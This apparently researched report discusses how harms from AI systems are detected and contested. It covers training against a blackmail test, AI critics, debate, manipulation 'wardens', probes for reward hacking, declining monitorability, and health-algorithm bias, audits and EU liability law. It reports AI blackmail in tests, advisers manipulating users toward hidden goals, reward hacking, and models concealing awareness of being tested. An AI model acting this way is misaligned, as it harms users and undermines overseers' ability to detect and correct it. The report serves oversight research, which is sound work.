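| Claude resists them and explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples are a good case of a correction that spread to situations unlike those in training. They looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misconduct. The quality of the reasoning mattered too, as the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice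 to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Correcting a model's behavior in one kind of situation may not correct it in others, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on invented temptations similar to those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. More generally, training against visible signs of misconduct can make the remaining misconduct harder to see.

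Examples of good conduct often fit more than one lesson. A model trained on an example of Claude refusing to blackmail an engineer could learn to avoid blackmail, to avoid coercion of any kind, or to behave well around engineers. Researchers at Anthropic have therefore proposed a separate stage of training that starts with documents about the principles the model should follow and the reasons for them, then moves to examples of conduct that fits those principles.

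Complaints have the same ambiguity. "This page is too slow" identifies a problem on one page, while "you never tried it on an ordinary phone" identifies a habit that causes many problems. A company that trains its system on the second kind of complaint has a better chance of fixing problems that no customer has found. It still has to identify the right reason, and customers often know what is wrong but not why.

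Every success Kutasov and colleagues report concerns misconduct their tests could detect. They do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They also found that a model trained on Anthropic's principles answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the principles it could describe.

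### Testing for errors nobody can see

Nobody can count undetectable errors, so nobody can directly measure whether a correction has made them rarer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who rely on generalisation to tasks people can't judge must predict how a system will behave on those tasks, because they can't evaluate it directly. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as Burns and colleagues' small teacher models, and hide the correct answers from both teacher and student until they score the results.

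These experiments are useful for showing that a method fails, but their successes are harder to interpret. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their own results may be too optimistic. First, future systems will have learned how people think from vast amounts of human writing, so they may copy a human supervisor's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Second, GPT-4 had probably read human answers to questions like those in the tests, an advantage no system will have on questions that no human can answer.

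They began to address the second problem by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model still did significantly better than AlexNet. This is reassuring, though people can easily check what is in a photograph.

The test questions may also be too tidy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train on easy cases or use no human answers. They added distractions like those in real supervision. In one set of mathematics problems, a character in the question endorsed one of two solutions at random. In another test, 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the methods had to learn to recognise malicious ones. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and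 combining methods helped only partly.

Like planted errors, stand-ins require someone who knows the right answer, so researchers can learn little from them about errors that nobody could ever confirm. Researchers can at least check whether results get worse as the gap between supervisor and system widens. Results did get worse in Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles and Kordi and colleagues' difficulty levels.

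More data without correct answers would not solve the problem. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple kind of learning system by describing two possible worlds that look the same to a researcher without the correct answers. In one world, the student does worse than its teacher, with an average squared error of 4.25 against 3.25, while in the other it does better, with 8.25 against 11.25. Without correct answers, no procedure is guaranteed to tell the two worlds apart better than a coin toss. But the missing information is limited, so a modest number of correct answers may be enough.

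The website company would pay a security engineer to inspect a random sample of sites. If one site in ten has a hidden fault, a sample of 200 should contain about 20 faulty sites. After the company responds to complaints about slow pages, a new sample should contain about four if the correction spread fully to the hidden faults, and about 20 if it did not spread at all. For faults that no engineer can find, the company would have to rely on its theory of why the system makes mistakes.

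## Can AI assistants and automatic checks notice harms for people?

The correction loop needs somebody to notice the harm, and a helper can do that for the shopkeeper. If it tells him that strangers can read his customers' addresses on his website and shows him the page, he can confirm the leak and complain.

A security engineer could provide this help, but she may charge more than the website cost and will miss some faults. An AI system can check every page cheaply and may find faults that no engineer would. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of giving people AI helpers. A helper can fail by missing a harm, or by raising so many false alarms that the user stops paying attention.

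### Critics that look for errors

A critic is an AI system that reads a piece of work and lists what is wrong with it. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic built from GPT-5 to check published AI research. One copy of the model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second copy tries to remove the first one's false alarms. In 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, the critic reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

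People reviewed 316 of these reports and confirmed 263, so the critic's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, was 83.2%. To measure recall, the share of all errors that the critic reports, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The critic found 60% of them. If both rates held for an average paper, about 3.9 of the 4.66 reported mistakes would be real, and the critic would have missed about 2.6 more. Most of the mistakes it found were minor, but all of these papers had already passed peer review.

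In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI reviewers, some of which were the same model on different settings. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, for 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, about the same share as human peer reviewers caught in similar trials. Together, the 11 reviewers caught 93.

The seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted statements from one paper saying that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, readers couldn't rule out that the researchers had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no AI reviewer raised this possibility. People also have trouble noticing what is missing from an argument, so AI critics may be worst at finding the errors that users most need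 help finding.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter more as errors become rarer. Version 3 of the invented AI system, for example, makes 50 errors in a million tasks. Suppose a critic catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the sound work. It will report 30 real errors and about 10,000 false alarms, so a user who checks every report will find a real error in about one of every 330. If a second check removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the real errors, about 100 false alarms remain, and nearly one report in four is correct.

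The number of false alarms can also depend on how a system presents its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations broke one of the user's conditions, such as a low price, and at least one review always revealed the problem. Together the models rejected more than 99% of these. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked it. The rejection rates of the two Claude models barely changed. A company that judged the models only by the errors they caught would have considered even the one with the most false alarms nearly perfect.

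### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides which is right. Developers would train each system to win. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The judge asks each system for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, their disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. The judge then repeats the question for the half where the disagreement begins. Ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check without understanding the rest.

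In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

Those judges lacked facts, but they could understand a quotation once they saw it. There is weaker evidence that debate helps judges who lack skill. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Engels and colleagues estimated that debate across a wide gap in ability would do barely better than guessing.

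More recently, researchers have used debate to search for errors instead of choosing a winner. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate whether mathematical solutions were valid, then separately checked each error the debaters raised. This rejected 80.8% of the invalid solutions without rejecting any valid ones, up from 71.2% with repeated votes. No human judged these debates, and the problems had known answers.

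Debate also assumes that the honest side can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Christiano warned in 2020 that a debater might build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest opponent could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument. Other disputes have no single step that would settle them. Two systems could argue for hours over whether the man with the unpaid loan should forgive his brother without reaching a point that he could check.

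### A warden for the user

An AI helper can also work for the person another AI system is trying to influence. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an AI "warden" that follows a conversation between a user and an AI adviser and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block the adviser's messages or see the adviser's hidden reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser's help. They hired a job candidate, chose an investment, picked a business strategy and decided how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. Manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced their success by 38 to 45 percentage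 points in three scenarios, but by only 19 points in hiring, where the difference could have been due to chance.

Wardens also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user.

A warden's value therefore depends on how often advisers manipulate people. In this experiment, it prevented 35 bad decisions for every 100 manipulative conversations, but also prevented 8.6 good decisions for every 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is manipulative (8.6 / (35 + 8.6)). If following a manipulative adviser is ten times as bad as ignoring an honest one, about one in 40 is enough. This calculation slightly understates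 the warden's value, because some of the lost good decisions did little damage. For example, people who refused an honest coding agent access to a whole folder usually offered it specific files instead.

The conversations lasted only nine to eleven turns, and each decision had a better and a worse option. The manufacturer who became locked into his adviser's software would have needed a warden with months of records and information about what leaving would cost him. The man who quarrelled with his brother would have needed one with information about what he hoped would come of the quarrel.

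### Asking the system what it knows

The AI system that did the work may already contain the information that something is wrong, so people could try asking it. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a system to report information it contains but has not disclosed. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner watches through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the owner would still believe the diamond was safe.

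If the system can predict what its machinery will do, its internal activity may well represent that the diamond is gone. The owner could train a second program, a reporter, to read that activity and answer questions about the diamond. But he can train it only on cases where he knows the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One would report what the system's internal activity represents, and the other would report what a person watching the camera would believe. The owner needs a reporter for the cases where the camera is misleading, and those are the only cases where the two would give different answers.

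Penalising complicated reporters might not favour the honest one, because imitating a human viewer could be simpler than translating the workings of an enormous model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found a conceivable failure for each training method they considered and left the problem open. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so some of the methods they rejected might still work in practice.

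Asking an AI assistant to flag harmful conversations already works fairly well when the harm is something users are trying to do with the assistant. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, it is a different and probably harder question whether a system would report that its own advice had harmed a satisfied user. The comparison also leaves out any harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifier rated safe.

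Another approach avoids training on human answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses one AI model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The researchers trained the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, so a description does well if it carries the information needed to reconstruct the activity, regardless of what a human viewer would have believed. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was taking part in a test but had not said so. But the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers had to confirm such findings by other means.

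Tools can also look for one known signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its reward instead of doing its task, and describes probes that detect it. Such probes should be most useful for misconduct that people already recognise, because finding the signal requires examples.

None of these tools is dependable enough to replace human judgment yet. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's tools for reading models' internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and that reading models' written reasoning may catch fewer problems as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute had judged in May, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing methods largely work well on today's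 systems. But in the institute's own tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make these methods work are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### Proofs that a computer can check

Automatic checking has had its clearest success in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few accepted axioms. It applies the same rules however difficult the proof is and whoever wrote it.

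In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, a number calculated like the determinant but without minus signs. Determinants can be calculated quickly, but the theorem says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a permanent must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the matrix's size. Very few people could evaluate such a proof unaided, but anyone with a suitable computer can run Lean on it.

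People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. VP ≠ VNP is about calculations that can store and reuse intermediate results. If the person writing the definitions had accidentally ruled out such reuse, Lean could have accepted a proof of a weaker theorem under the same name. Reading the definitions is far easier than following the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

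The same problem arises with software. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but a specification for a hospital's record system has many more places where an omission could go unnoticed.

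A developer could give the shopkeeper a proof that nobody can read his customers' addresses without logging in. But someone would have to think of that requirement first, and the proof would not help him if a thief stole his password. Cost is another obstacle. Nie and colleagues note that translating research proofs into a formal language remains expensive, although AI systems now do much of this work.

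Most of the harms that people fail to notice have no formal definition. Nobody knows how to specify, in terms a computer could check, what it means for advice to serve the man with the brother or for citizens to keep their influence over the state. Someone could write down a precise proxy, such as a minimum number of elections, but a government could provably meet it while its politicians left every decision to AI.

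### Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out

For work without formal proofs, the best reply to doubts about AI helpers is that a flaw is easier to check than to find. A person who is told about a particular error can concentrate on it instead of searching the whole work. The shopkeeper could never have found the leak himself, but he can see the addresses once the helper opens the page.

Nie and colleagues measured this difference in an AI model that judged answers to research-level mathematics problems. When the model judged whole solutions, it ranked an invalid one as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged specific alleged errors, it ranked a serious one above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

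They used this to build a system with two parts. The first searches the whole solution, then smaller and smaller pieces, and lists as many possible errors as it can. The second judges each one separately. When allowed to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, the system rejected 58.0% of invalid ones, compared with 35.9% when the same model voted repeatedly on whole solutions. Nie and colleagues then ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

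People benefit in the same way, as the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did once they could review evidence from AI checkers. This is encouraging for people who want to contest a harm, because if they can confirm it, they have something definite to show a reviewer.

A helper is less useful when the flaw it points out is hard to check, and no use when nobody could ever confirm it. A larger difficulty arises when the helper reports nothing. If it tells a shopkeeper that his website has a leak, he can look at the page. If it reports no leak, he cannot tell whether the site is safe or the helper missed something. Easy checking therefore protects people from false alarms, but it does not reveal the harms a helper misses.

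### Blind spots that helpers share

Adding more helpers works well if they miss different things. Litvak's 11 AI reviewers did to some extent, since together they caught 22 more errors than the best of them caught alone. But their misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, the product of their individual miss rates. All 11 missed seven of the 100 errors, when the expected number was close to zero. Running the same model three times found nothing new.

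AI reviewers also tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the three AI models came from different companies.

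Overlap can be fine, because any reviewer who notices a serious flaw should report it, but it means that ten AI reviewers offer less variety than ten people. Kim and colleagues also found that no human reviewer had mentioned 26% of the issues AI reviewers raised, and that AI reviewers had weaknesses people did not share, such as a limited grasp of the methods used in particular subfields. A mixed panel should therefore miss less than one made up only of people or only of AI systems.

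Repeating a review can create false confidence. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers missed the mistake, as did leading AI models in 12 rounds of review. Nie and colleagues' own system, which searches a proof piece by piece, eventually found it. In this case at least, changing the search method helped more than repeating the same review.

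Shared blind spots are most dangerous when an AI assistant resembles the system it checks. Suppose a company uses one model to write its reports and a copy of that model to review them. The first model will already have avoided many of the errors its copy could detect, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones the copy cannot detect. A review that finds no errors is therefore poor evidence that the report is sound, and a third copy would add very little. Similarly, when developers remove the errors that people complain about, the remaining errors are disproportionately ones people do not notice.

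### Who contests the helper?

An AI assistant that looks for harms has its own objective, and its developers may have given it the wrong one. People who need the assistant because they cannot judge AI work may be unable to judge the assistant's work either. A second assistant could check the first, but somebody would then have to check the second.

This regress can end wherever people can check something for themselves. It ends quickly for the exposed addresses, because the shopkeeper can see them. For a formal proof, it ends with a statement that specialists can read and with Lean's core program, which is small enough for them to examine. It may have no good stopping point for a warning that an adviser has slowly changed someone's values.

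A helper can also be simpler than the system it watches. The warden in the human experiment used an older, weaker model than the manipulative adviser did. In more than 16,000 simulated conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues found that even wardens much weaker than their opponents reduced manipulation by 21.2 percentage points on average. A user could choose an older model whose faults people know well. Engels and colleagues' estimates suggest that this protection would weaken if the gap in ability grew too wide.

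Who supplies the helper also matters. A company that sells both an investment adviser and the warden that monitors it earns more when the warden gives fewer warnings. An independent warden would avoid this conflict, but users could still trust it too much. Participants rated their trust in the experimental warden at 3.9 out of 5, although manipulative advisers still succeeded in nearly a third of the conversations it monitored.

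Contestation would do little to correct this, because people notice a helper's false alarms much more easily than the harms it misses. Suppose a helper raises 100 false alarms a month and misses 40 harms. Users complain about half of the false alarms but discover and complain about only one in 20 of the missed harms, so the company receives 52 complaints. The company then makes the helper less sensitive, which reduces false alarms to 10 but raises missed harms to 80. At the same rates, complaints fall to 9. The company takes this 83% drop as an improvement, although the helper now misses twice as many harms.

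The company could avoid this mistake by planting known harms and counting how many its helper reports. The test would need to include omissions and slow changes as well as wrong numbers, and it could cover only kinds of harm somebody had already thought of.

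## Can audits, statistics and law find harms that no individual can?

An AI helper usually checks one piece of work at a time, but some harms show up only when somebody compares thousands of cases. Suppose a company sells software that prepares tax returns. The old version makes a mistake that costs the customer money in 5.0% of returns, and a new AI version makes one in 5.5%. Among a million customers, the new version adds 5,000 such mistakes. Most affected customers never find the mistake, and those who do don't know how often other people's returns go wrong.

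### How many cases it takes

A statistician could compare customers of the two versions, but error rates also vary by chance. With 1,000 customers in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two rates by about one percentage point, which is twice the gap she is looking for. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To meet that standard, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance variation. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs this many people:

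*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 5.5% and 5.0%, *n* is about 31,000. With only 1,000 people in each group, she would have about an 8% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so distinguishing 5.25% from 5.0% takes about 122,000 in each group.

A company with a million customers could make this comparison in an afternoon if it already recorded the mistakes. If accountants had to find them by rechecking 62,000 returns at half an hour each, the work would take 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years for one accountant. Small harms take little work to find when outcomes such as deaths or unpaid loans are already on file, but much more when an expert has to judge every case.

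The statistician does not have to suspect a particular harm in advance. She could test 100 outcomes, although at the usual 5% threshold she should expect about five false alarms even if nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold can keep the risk of any false alarm across all 100 tests at 5%, and it raises the number of people needed in each group only to about 74,000.

She does need a comparison group. If the company moved all its customers to the new version on the same day, she could compare them only with last year's customers, who filed under different tax rules. The company can avoid this problem by leaving a random group on the old version for a while. Nobody can do the same for a whole society once AI systems advise every government and write most of the news. Comparing early adopters with late ones helps, but the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

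Larger samples don't help with outcomes that nobody measures. The man whose AI assistant drafts his family messages may have less to say to his relatives, but no database records this.

Even a clear statistical result does not show who was harmed, just as the biased lender's refused applicants could not tell which of them had lost a loan to the bias. If the new tax software adds mistakes and prevents none, one in eleven of its customers' mistakes is due to the change. A court that required each customer to show that the new version more likely than not caused their mistake would therefore reject every claim, including the valid ones. The company would still have good reason to fix the software based on the statistics.

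### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

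Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

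This happened because the algorithm's makers had trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence of several possible reasons why Black patients received less care, including poverty, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

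No patient could have worked this out, because a patient who missed out saw neither her score nor the medical records of healthier people with the same score. She was simply not offered a place in a programme she might never have heard of. Even doctors, who knew their patients, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

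An ordinary audit could have missed the bias too. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, so an auditor who tested how well the algorithm met its objective of predicting cost would have found almost nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which let them compare the scores with patients' health.

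The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and when the paper appeared they were still planning to put the improvements into use. But the trial reached the last step of the correction loop, changing the objective, without any patient having to complain.

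### Audits or appeals

In October 2013 the state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for handling unemployment claims, and accusations of fraud soared. By 2015 the system had marked 40,195 claims as fraudulent by algorithm alone. An investigation found that about 85% of these accusations, roughly 34,000, were false. The state agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because Michigan imposes large penalties for unemployment fraud.

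Many people would respond to such a scandal by demanding a right of appeal to a human. According to *The right to human decision*, jurisdictions covering most of the world's population have endorsed some form of this right. The American law professor Aziz Huq thinks the right may do more harm than good. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that regulators should require audits of the whole system instead of relying on individual appeals.

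Huq's first reason is that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding he traces to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He also expects appeals to come from people with money and confidence, whether or not the algorithm was wrong about them. Rich parents might appeal against a low grade their child deserved, and win. Pupils whose grades are too high will not appeal, so the errors that remain will fall mainly on poorer families. An audit could count all the errors, show who suffers from them and make the designers justify their choices against the best available technology.

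MiDAS fits poorly with the claim about human review. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud accusations were false, roughly half the rate for the algorithm alone. Huq is unfair to the staff in calling this not much better than flipping a coin. If one claim in 20 were fraudulent, about 95% of accusations made by coin flip would be false.

His argument is stronger for harms that people cannot perceive, since nobody appeals against those. But it is hard to choose what to audit. The Society of Actuaries' evaluation compared predicted costs with actual costs, and another evaluation of that kind would also have missed the bias. Complaints can help auditors choose a better measure, and can reveal facts that no audit would find, such as that a lender's file contains someone else's records. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest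 AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. Having both seems better, because an audit that lowers the overall error rate does not help a person MiDAS has already fined.

### Who contests AI, and what succeeds

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Individuals usually started the dispute when a system had harmed them in an obvious way, for example through a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's bad advice. When the harm was spread thinly or hard to trace, public-interest groups more often acted on behalf of everyone exposed. Unions and other professional groups sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators also brought challenges.

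Challenges succeeded fastest when people could see the harm, knew who had caused it and could point to an easy alternative. Four disputes ended within the year they began. One was over England's exam grades, one was over Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, and two led to the shutdown of chatbots.

Challenges to thinly spread harms were less successful. Job applicants alleged that screening tools made by Workday, a software company, discriminated against them, but the alleged harm was spread across thousands of applicants and many employers. Workday argued that employers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected that argument, but the case was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote. Campaigns against harms that had not happened yet also tended to stall, especially when they threatened an institution's central interests. Pi and colleagues cite an open letter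 calling for a pause in AI development as one example.

Groups that won often had to wait for the remedy. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged a formula that set their Medicaid budgets, and the state said the formula was a trade secret. They argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully carried out the settlement.

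Pi and colleagues drew on news reports, court papers and a database of AI incidents, so every dispute they studied began with someone noticing a problem. Their findings can show which perceived harms are hard to contest, but not how many harms go unperceived. Patients who missed out because of the health algorithm could not have appeared in such a sample before researchers found the bias.

### Harm to society as a whole

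Smuha (2021) explains in *Beyond the individual* why the law deals badly with harm spread thinly across many people. She distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a face-recognition system that works badly for people of colour. If the police wrongly stop a man because of it, he suffers an individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm is damage to an interest that all citizens share, such as living in a country that treats people equally, so it also affects people the system never scans.

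Courts mostly hear from individuals who can show that someone has violated their rights. Smuha gives three reasons why people harmed by AI may never come forward. Under what she calls the knowledge gap problem, they do not notice the harm because they cannot see how an AI system works or that anyone is using it. If they do notice, they struggle to prove the cause. Under the threshold problem, the harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit. For example, if an AI pricing system overcharges two million people by $3 a month, it takes $72 million a year, but no customer will sue over $36. Under the egocentrism problem, people accept a practice that harms others because they gain from it personally. A voter may happily trade her data for a free service, and a campaign may then use that data to manipulate her neighbours.

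Environmental law faced similar problems, since a factory can poison a river slowly without doing provable damage to any one person. Smuha proposes borrowing its solutions. A public authority would have to publish an assessment and invite comments before adopting an AI system that might affect democracy or the rule of law. A public agency would monitor the effects of AI on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution. Any member of the public could challenge an authority that broke these rules, even without showing personal harm.

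Statistics are well suited to measuring collective harm, because a researcher can add up what happened to individuals, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Societal harm is much harder to measure. Smuha admits that an oil spill is easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law, though she suggests breaking such concepts into parts that an agency can track. An agency could, for instance, count how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. If the number fell to zero, the officials might have stopped thinking for themselves, or the recommendations might have become very good.

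Other researchers also find such harms hard to govern. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and lists difficulty in perceiving harm among the sources of large-scale risk, along with cumulative effects and unclear responsibility. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, concludes that EU rules still do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Gradual disempowerment would be an extreme example, since it could happen even if every company obeyed the law.

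### Which laws wait for a complaint?

Several existing or forthcoming laws could help people who suffer harm from AI. They differ in who has to act first.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Right to contest an automated decision (EU data-protection law, Article 22) | Has applied since 2018 | The affected person objects |
| Right to an explanation (EU AI Act, Article 86) | Original start date was August 2026; related duties postponed to December 2027 | The affected person asks |
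| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The injured person sues |
| Collective actions under the EU AI Act | Available since July 2026 | A consumer organisation sues |
| Incident reports in California | Required since January 2026 | The developer discovers an incident |
| Incident reports in New York | Required from January 2027 | The developer learns of an incident |
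| Independent audits in Illinois | Required from 2028 | A date in the calendar |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers significant decisions that computers make without human involvement. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law does not say how to judge the quality of the human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a bill separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

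Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human took part. It gives people a right to an explanation when such a decision affects them "in a way that they consider to have an adverse impact". A patient who does not know that an algorithm has passed her over cannot consider the decision adverse, so she will not ask for an explanation.

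The right in Article 86 may already apply, but developers do not yet have to supply the information that would make it useful. *EU AI Act Article 86* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July amendments, does not list Article 86 among the changes. *EU AI Act Article 86* also explains that a bank or employer answering a request depends on information from the system's developer. The amendments postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems, which include systems for employment, education and credit, until 2 December 2027.

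The Product Liability Directive helps people who know they have suffered harm but cannot prove what caused it. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. Without these rules, many complaints about AI would fail because the claimant could not prove that the product was responsible.

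The directive also allows for late discovery. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. This would help someone whose illness developed long after a faulty AI system set the wrong dose, provided she found out in time. It would not help the pupil whose AI tutor left her weak at algebra, because the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

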